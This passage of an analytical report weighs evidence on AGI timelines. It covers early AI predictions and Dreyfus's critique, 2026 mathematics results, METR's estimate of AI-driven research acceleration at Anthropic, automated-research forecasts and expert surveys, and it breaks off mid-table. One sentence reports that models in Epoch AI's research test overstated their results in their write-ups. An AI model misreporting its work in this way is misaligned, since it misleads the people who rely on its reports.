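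Bold predictions followed. In 1958, Simon and Newell wrote that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

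The chess prediction came true in 1997, 29 years late. When the theorem prediction came true depends largely on what counts as important. In 1996 an automated prover settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about 60 years, but few mathematicians outside that specialty had been waiting for the answer. By a stricter standard, the prediction came true in 2026.

The early programs searched through combinations of steps, and the number of combinations explodes as problems get larger, so programs that could handle short proofs failed at long ones. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill made this a central criticism in a report for the British government's science funding body, and funding for AI research in Britain fell sharply.

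### The first-step fallacy and Dreyfus's own record

In the 1960s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, called the researchers' mistake the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that whoever has taken the first step toward a goal can reach it by taking more steps of the same kind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this central to his criticism of AI. He argued that someone who climbs a hill has gained height but has no assurance of reaching the sky by climbing further, and that there may be a serious obstacle ahead that can't be seen from the hill.

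Dreyfus had attacked the field in a 1965 paper for RAND called *Alchemy and AI*. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh judge much of Dreyfus's paper astoundingly prescient, especially for an outsider. He correctly predicted that the optimism would fade, and he identified a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He also had good reasons, because he saw that ordinary language is full of ambiguity, that people resolve it by understanding the context, and that the programs of the time had no way to do this.

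Dreyfus then went too far, suggesting that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, that nobody could work directly toward building intelligent machines, and that people would eventually have to consider machines that weren't digital. In 1967 a chess program called Mac Hack beat him. Digital computers went on to beat the best human chess players, translate most texts well enough to be understood, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, despite its ambiguous clues. Bar-Hillel made a similar mistake in 1960, when he argued that a computer could never reliably translate "The box was in the pen" because it wouldn't know that a box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Language models now routinely handle such sentences.

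Dreyfus was right that the methods of 1965 would stall, but he didn't foresee that researchers would find others. In the comments on the case study, a reader called him a stopped clock. A critic who says "never" about every possible AI achievement will be right about each one until it happens, and his answer doesn't help us predict when that will be. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus still deserved credit for getting the reasons right.

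### How well the objection holds up

The first-step fallacy can be expressed with a Bayes factor. The Logic Theorist was about as likely to appear in the 1950s if human-level AI was 20 years away as if it was 80 years away. Its Bayes factor was therefore close to 1, and Simon should hardly have changed his estimate of the date. The same reasoning applies to any single success today. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not imply that AI will soon be able to run a hospital.

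Progress in many fields at once is stronger evidence that progress will continue than success in one. In the 1960s, each success needed its own program. The Logic Theorist proved theorems and Samuel's program played checkers, but neither could do the other's task. Today, one general method, training large neural networks on text and then rewarding them for success, produces models that write software, prove theorems and translate. Dan Williams writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software in 2026. Within mathematics, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) covers geometry, group theory, coding theory and quantum complexity, among other fields. If a serious obstacle were just ahead, we'd expect the method to have run into it in at least some of these fields.

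The fields where AI has been most impressive all provide reliable, easily obtained feedback and an almost unlimited supply of practice problems. It is easy to check whether a proof compiles, a program passes its tests, or an attack on a piece of software works. An obstacle that affects only work without such feedback could easily have gone unnoticed in all three fields. A forecaster who treats each field as an independent success therefore counts some of the same evidence several times.

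Dreyfus's most extreme position, that there is no reason to think AI has made any progress toward human-level intelligence, is no longer tenable, because AI can now do a good deal of cognitive work that it couldn't do ten years ago. His objection still applies to predictions of when AI will do the rest. If the remaining work is harder than everything done so far, AI could do most cognitive tasks by 2030 and still not be AGI in 2036.

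Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the skeptics, reaches a similar view. He thinks the best skeptical arguments show at most that people who expect superintelligence soon are wrong about how fast and how much things will change, not about the direction. Whether AGI is probable by 2036, however, depends on the speed of change.

### How far the results should move a forecast

Almost nobody expected these results so soon. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher put a comparable achievement in about 2054, and Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. How much the results should shorten AGI timelines depends on how much more surprising they would be if AGI were decades away than if it were near, not just on how surprising they were.

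Suppose a forecaster in 2025 put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 15%, as Cotra's 2020 model did, and the chance of results like these by the end of 2026 at 5%. Those two numbers don't determine how much of the 5% comes from futures in which AGI arrives by 2036.

| Chance of the results if AGI comes by 2036 | Chance of the results if it doesn't | Bayes factor | AGI by 2036 rises from 15% to |
|---|---|---|---|
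| 8% | 4.5% | 1.8 | 24% |
| 12% | 3.8% | 3.2 | 36% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 8.3 | 60% |

The forecaster is equally surprised in every row, but only in the last does AGI by 2036 become probable.

The history of computer chess is a reason to prefer the upper rows. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and couldn't do anything else. People have made much the same assumption about the Riemann hypothesis. According to Kai Williams, Yudkowsky said people had named it in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Naming a test in advance prevents people from picking whatever AI happens to have done and calling it decisive, but it doesn't show that the test measures general ability. Williams thinks AI could solve the hardest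 mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Still, the comparison with chess probably understates the evidence. Engineers built Deep Blue for one game, while Claude is a general model that people also use to write letters and debug code. Chess also has fixed rules and a fixed board. Tao said in March, before any of the four results, that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that solving one takes a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

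Benjamin Todd's forecasts are a rare example of what someone who took short timelines seriously expected before the results. In 2025 he thought it about as likely as not that AI would be able to speed up its own development by around 2030. Yet Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that he gave only a 7% chance to AI solving a problem of this kind by December 2027. If both estimates were right, the chance of such a result was at most about 14% even if AI would be able to speed up its own development by around 2030. The results were therefore surprising on short timelines too, which is a reason to keep the Bayes factor modest.

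Todd says he was so far off because he had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, which AI was learning to solve quickly, and problems that need a new insight. The gap turned out to be small. Anyone who expected AGI to take decades because machines couldn't have new ideas has therefore lost their main reason for doubt. The results matter much less to people who doubted that AI could learn on the job or handle tasks where feedback is slow and vague, since they could have predicted superhuman mathematics in 2026 without expecting AGI before 2050.

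The four famous results should also count as less than four separate updates, because they came within three months of each other, from similar models at two companies, and the later ones were less surprising after the first. The later results still weren't certain, since Kai Williams reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance to AI solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year. All four results also overlap with the rise in METR's time horizons, which reflects much of the same progress in training models on tasks that a computer can grade.

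For someone who hasn't already accounted for that rise, a Bayes factor of 2 or 3 for all the mathematics results together seems reasonable. It would raise a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 to between 26% and 35%, still well short of 50%. An equally sudden improvement at work that no computer can grade, such as managing a long project with shifting goals, would be stronger evidence, because people who expect AGI to take decades would find it much harder to explain.

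## The 2026 measurement of faster AI research at Anthropic

Computers can't grade some of the work in AI research, because someone has to decide which ideas are worth testing. AI research also matters more for timelines than other jobs, since AI that speeds up its own development could reach AGI sooner than past trends suggest. AI companies had said for some time that this speedup had begun, but outsiders could do little to check. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that acceleration is due to AI.

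### What METR measured

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from August 12 to October 29. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

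The main public evidence is the trend in AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The interval is based on one method of analysis, so the true uncertainty is wider. With other methods, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

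dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a tier of models above its previous largest, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The difference matters for forecasting because a company can't move up to a new tier of models every few months. The old trend was about 15 AECI points a year and the recent one is 29, while a slope of 1.63 times the old one would give about 25. So even on this reading, progress is much faster than before. A jump with no change in slope would fit the public models, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that it doesn't fit once the internal models are included.

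Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August, it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The agreement suggests that METR's arithmetic is sound, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both METR and Anthropic used Anthropic's data.

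Readers can't check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR disclosed that a majority of the evidence it found most informative had been removed. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a financial reason to show fast progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the whole industry to slow down, and METR had no financial stake in the answer. It seems reasonable to trust METR about what it saw, but to give the result less weight than one that other researchers could reproduce.

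Like METR's time horizons, AECI mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so the rapid growth of time horizons in 2026 already reflects some of the progress AECI measures. The more important new claim is about what caused that progress.

### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Forecasters have combined the 80% with the measured slope. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra progress is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72. The speedup due to AI is then

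1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72,

or about 1.7. Removing AI's contribution would leave progress at about 1.2 times the old pace.

Both inputs, the slope and the share of the extra progress that AI caused, could easily be different. If AI caused half of the extra progress, the speedup due to AI would be 1.45. If it caused 80% but the true slope was 1.4, the speedup would be 1.32.

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80%. METR could say publicly that it was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But companies also use compute to run experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR didn't rule out experiment compute as an important cause. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but changed his mind over the next few weeks.

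His calculation uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling experiment compute multiplies the pace of software progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Software is only part of overall progress, so Tadepalli calculates that the doubling would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even with no help from AI. He thinks it very likely that Anthropic increased its experiment compute faster than usual. When AI lets researchers try more ideas, the company has good reason to give them more chips for testing.

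Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, extends this by assuming that the company increases experiment compute in proportion to the gain in labor. With Greenblatt's exponents, labor then accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. Multiplying labor's 55% by METR's 80% gives 44% for AI itself, which lowers the speedup due to AI from 1.7 to about 1.4.

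This argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do, and Tadepalli has no data on what it did. He also assumes that each additional chip costs the same, but the company must either buy scarce chips or take them from training runs and paying customers. He calculates that AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause of the whole gain.

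The source of the gain matters for a forecast, though, because a company can move chips to experiments only until its other uses have none to spare. After that, compute for experiments can grow only as fast as the company's total supply of chips. If added experiment compute accounted for nearly half the gain, the next doubling of the pace will be harder to achieve than the last.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor uplift

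To double the overall pace, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps.

Cotra treats capability as effective compute, assuming that every AECI point represents the same percentage increase in it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If algorithms used to supply half of the progress, their contribution has to triple to double the overall rate, from one half of the old rate to one and a half times it. If they used to supply two-thirds, their contribution has to grow 2.5-fold. Because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain,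 she uses a range of 2 to 3.

She next assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, and that experiment compute has stayed on its old trend. The pace of discovery is then proportional to the square root of the product of labor and experiment compute. With the same compute, doubling the pace requires four times as much labor and tripling it requires nine times as much, so a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms becomes 4 to 9 for labor.

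The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months they would need an uplift of maybe 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

The result depends heavily on how much of the speedup is due to AI. The table repeats her first two steps for several values of that share, but leaves out the allowance for harder ideas.

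| Overall speedup due to AI | Labor uplift if algorithms supplied half of past progress | Labor uplift if they supplied two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

With Tadepalli's division of the credit between AI and compute, researchers need to be only about three times as fast.

A tenfold uplift of this kind is an extraordinary claim. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with everything they do sped up, including reading, thinking and talking to each other. This is different from each researcher becoming a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt uses the same definition, which he calls serial labor acceleration. He thought it very unlikely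 at the time that Anthropic's AIs were providing even a fourfold speedup of this kind.

Cotra's figure matches what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, staff chose an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work, and the reported speedup reached 12-fold in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already judged that an Anthropic staff survey was of little use for assessing the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

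Tadepalli argues that if AI made everyone seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its frontier models. He suspects few people at Anthropic would agree to either trade. He adds that someone who picks "12x" from a list of multiples might not say they had become 1,100% more productive.

OpenAI did ask its researchers about trades like these. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's model, the labor uplift L that just makes up for losing 30% of the compute satisfies

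L^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1,

which gives an L of about 1.3. The answer about headcount gives nearly the same number. Tadepalli calculates that an uplift of that size would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

This question is better than the one in the Slack polls, but it measures something different. GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding assistant, so 1.3 is the gain from replacing a good AI with a better one, not the gain from having AI at all. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the full uplift would be about 2. OpenAI may also be getting less out of its models than Anthropic does. Tadepalli expects that the true uplift at Anthropic was higher than OpenAI's survey implies, but well below 7.

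He also points to Google DeepMind. Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting it among the leaders because they expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Then the Gemini 4 models caught up on public benchmarks. If AI assistance largely determined how fast a company progressed, a company with weaker assistants should have fallen further behind. DeepMind might still lag in its unreleased models, and it has a great deal of compute and talent, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

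An uplift between 2 and 5 seems to fit the evidence better than 10. That would still speed up people's research remarkably, but a forecast that starts from it will give a later date for full automation than one that starts from 10.

### Tests of AI doing research on its own

Speeding up researchers is different from replacing them, and AI has so far done poorly in direct tests of replacement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI gave models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

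In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with no published answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These tests and METR's measurement could both be right. An AI that writes the code, runs the experiments and plots the results can save a researcher a lot of time even if its own ideas are poor. But the tests make a tenfold uplift harder to believe. Suppose AI does part of a researcher's work instantly and doesn't help with the rest. If that part used to take half the researcher's time, the uplift is twofold. For a tenfold uplift, it must have taken 90% of the time. Choosing questions, interpreting strange results and deciding what to try next would have to fit into the remaining 10%, or AI would have to speed them up as well.

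Researchers can partly get around this by testing ten ideas instead of thinking carefully about which one is best. This is more attractive when code is easy to produce, but it uses more experiment compute, which is where Tadepalli says the gains come from.

The evidence covers only two research questions and one training method, and Anthropic's staff use models that outsiders can't test. The low scores from October may be a poor guide to the models of 2027. But they do show which ability was missing, and SAR requires that ability, because a company wouldn't choose AI over the world's best human research team if the AI's ideas were much worse.

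### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

The AI Futures Project started its November update from the speedup of 1.7, which put the real world about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress doesn't speed up further |
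| Continue the growth in staff's reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 | The staff reports are roughly right |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 | The last tasks are no harder to automate |
| Continue the growth in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more than the last |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | Sometime in 2027 | Software progress alone can run away |
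| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR | February 2027 | The speedup of 1.7 is correct |

Research taste is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In the middle case of the full model, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Epoch's experiment gives some reason to doubt that, at least for the AI models it tested.

The close agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the methods start from METR's estimate or from other data that Anthropic supplied. An error in those inputs could move most of the dates together. Most of the methods also extend a trend that is a year old or less.

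The last method filters simulated futures. The group's model generates many of them, each with different values for unknowns such as how quickly research taste improves. The forecasters kept only those in which the speedup from AI reached 1.7 in November 2026, and in the median of these, SAR arrives in February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the median date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in most of the futures that passed the first filter.

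Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. In August, Kokotajlo had put even odds on SAR before 2029. Such an unlikely observation is strong evidence that the model was wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show where. The few futures in the model that pass the filter may have reached 1.7 for reasons that have little to do with what happened at Anthropic. The forecasters looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

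The filter also assumes the 1.7 is correct, but METR could have overestimated it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gave a speedup that large a 4% chance, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it was real. If METR would also report one 10% of the time when the true speedup was smaller, its report raises the chance that the speedup is real to only 25%. If METR would make that mistake just 2% of the time, the chance rises to about 63%. Readers therefore need to know how reliable METR's judgment is, but because of the redactions they can't see most of what went into it.

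Among people outside the group, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already reported a speedup of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

Lifland and colleagues weighed all these methods when they concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The evidence makes that date quite possible, but it is probable only if the measured speedup is mostly real and mostly due to AI, and if models acquire good research judgment within about a year. The tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues found little of that judgment.

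### Whether faster research would feed on itself

The earliest dates also depend on the speedup compounding, meaning that better AI makes research faster, which produces better AI sooner. Cotra writes that if the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that this feedback is much too weak. He wrote in September, before METR's report, and estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. In the simplest version of such a loop, one unit of improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce g more units, those produce g² more, and so on. The total is

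1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. If g has to reach 1 for the loop to sustain itself and is now 5 to 10 times too small, it lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Each improvement is then worth 11% to 25% more than it would be without feedback, which is useful but nowhere near explosive.

Naam's main reason is that progress keeps getting harder. AI companies have needed exponentially more chips, money and researchers to keep improving at a steady rate, so some of the help from better AI may only offset the growing difficulty. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the available data. He admits that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data.

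METR's report, which supplied some of that data, weakens Naam's argument. Progress at Anthropic has accelerated, and the acceleration is easier to see in the internal models, which Naam couldn't observe. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. But one doubling doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself. A large one-time gain from automating most coding would look much the same for a year and then level off.

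*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical analysis, concludes that growth toward infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. The time needed to design a model, train it and put it to work on the next one would have to shrink rapidly toward zero. If training alone takes two months, there can be at most six of these cycles a year, however capable the models become. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so progress could still be very fast without the most extreme explosion.

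In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defends a forecast of superintelligence by 2030, even though he accepts much of what skeptics say about current models. He has argued for a year and a half that the models' inability to learn on the job makes them less productive, and he thinks it is wrong to say that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His forecast relies on AI speeding up AI research until it produces systems without these weaknesses.

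AGI by 2036 doesn't require a runaway loop. If Anthropic kept improving its models at twice the old pace, the next ten years would bring twenty years' worth of progress at the old pace. Even 1.4 times the old pace would bring fourteen years' worth. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith makes a related point about safety. He doubts that the whole discussion should center on an explosion, and in introducing Naam's essay he wrote that AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most respects with or without one. Naam's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt superintelligence in 2027, but a much weaker reason to doubt AGI by 2036.

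### From automated AI research to AGI

SAR means AI is better at AI research, not that it can do a lawyer's or a manager's job. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. For that to happen, the other abilities would have to follow SAR within months. Suppose SAR has a 75% chance of arriving in 2027. For TED-AI to have a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, it must follow by the end of 2027 in two out of three of the cases where SAR arrives that year.

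The usual argument for such a short gap is that automated researchers could work on whatever AI still does badly. They would never tire, companies could run huge numbers of them, and they could design training for each missing skill. If the skills are missing because nobody has found the right method, this could work very quickly.

Tadepalli objects that AI may lack some skills because it lacks the data to learn them. To learn how to treat a chronic illness, a model might need to see how thousands of patients respond over months or years, and better algorithms can't make the patients respond sooner. He points out that people with long timelines often accept that AI research could be automated and dispute only whether that would give AI these skills. METR studied progress toward automating AI research, so its findings give them no reason to change their minds about what would happen afterward.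 Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible in general but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

The objection applies most strongly to the earliest dates. If SAR arrives in 2028, eight years remain before the end of 2036. Companies could use that time to collect data from hospitals, courts and offices, and automated researchers could look for ways to learn from less data. People learn most professions in under ten years from far less data than a language model is trained on, so learning that fast is at least possible.

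The measured acceleration at Anthropic is the best-supported step in the argument from faster research to probable AGI. Most of METR's analyses show it, the company's own figures are consistent with it, and even the lowest estimate shows some acceleration, though a doubling may be an overestimate. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration has weaker support, because the reasons for the claim are secret and experiment compute is a credible alternative explanation. The prediction of SAR within a year or two has still weaker support. It is based mostly on extending short trends, and AI lacked the crucial ability in the few public tests of independent research. The step from SAR to nearly all cognitive work has the least support, because nobody has yet had an automated research team whose results could be compared with the prediction.

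That last step, from SAR to AGI, can determine whether AGI by 2036 is probable. If SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, AGI must follow within six years in 83% of those cases for this route alone to give it a 50% chance. If AGI follows in only half of them, the route gives 30%, and most of the other 20 percentage points must come from slower progress that doesn't depend on automating AI research.

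## Surveys and forecasters: what they expected and how they scored

Lifland and colleagues study AI timelines for a living. Most of the thousands of other people surveyed, including AI researchers who rarely make forecasts and skilled forecasters who don't work on AI, expect AGI much later. The dates for many of their shorter-range forecasts have now passed, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened.

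### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of people who publish AI research. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those tasks include physical ones, so this standard is stricter than this report's definition of AGI.

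In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Six years later, the date had moved only to 2059, according to *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). In October 2023, after ChatGPT came out, 2,778 researchers answered nearly the same questions, and the date moved to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Some of the shift may come from a change in who answered, because AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues in 2023 and only two in 2022.

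That survey's two wordings, which put the 50% dates 69 years apart, also give different answers for the next ten years.

| Milestone in the 2023 survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

A straight line between the two dates in the first row gives a chance of about 28% by the end of 2036, and the second row gives slightly under 10%. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of the last job a machine could take over, while "task" makes them think of typical ones, but we can't tell from the survey which answer is closer to what they believe. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the date by another 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. On either wording, AGI by 2036 is well short of probable, though the chance is too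 high to ignore.

The researchers have a poor record on nearer-term questions. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later they said 2025, although models could arguably do it already. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the forecast date for AI to solve a famous open math problem was 2054, which was almost three decades too late.

### The forecasting panels

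Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a fixed panel that includes AI scientists, company leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy during a year of a forecasting tournament run by American intelligence agencies, or who did extremely well on a similar public site. Superforecasters earned the title mostly on questions about geopolitics.

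When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in April and May 2026, superforecasters gave answers close to the experts'. They saw an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, with a median date of 2047 if it does, compared with 2050 for the experts. The experts' answers imply a less than 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. In 2022, a different group of superforecasters, using a different definition, gave AGI only a 21% chance by 2050, whereas the 2026 superforecasters' answers imply about 40% by 2047.

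The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9, comparable to agriculture, and 11% to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these make a 35% chance of something like transformative AI by 2040, higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. One reason may be that AI could transform the world without matching people at everything. Another may be that the 35% is an average, which a few very confident panelists can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians.

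The wording of an early question also caused trouble. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked how the panelists would eventually vote on which had happened. An answer of 25% for "rapid" could come from someone who is sure progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, or from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance and that everyone would recognize it. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented such answers as forecasts of what would happen, but corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after the blogger titotal and others objected. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

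METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a much smaller survey, found that the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%. A little over a year later, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The 8% forecast now looks low, although the two measures differ and 2029 is still some way off.

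### How the forecasts scored

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament about long-term risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025, on subjects from renewable energy to AI benchmarks. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached it in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42.

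Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries, so one such miss among dozens of questions could be bad luck. Todd's comparison of forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 makes that explanation seem less likely. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He writes that you'd have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they predicted in six months would take six to 18.

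Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the Institute's panel and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a competitive programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. He had been more optimistic than most panelists on both tests.

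He gives two reasons for these misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score grows at a steady exponential rate, it takes as long to rise from 10% to 20% as it took to rise from 2% to 4%, but he expected it to reach only 12% in that time.

People who followed AI more closely did better. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest project asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the 421 who answered. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

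| Question | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
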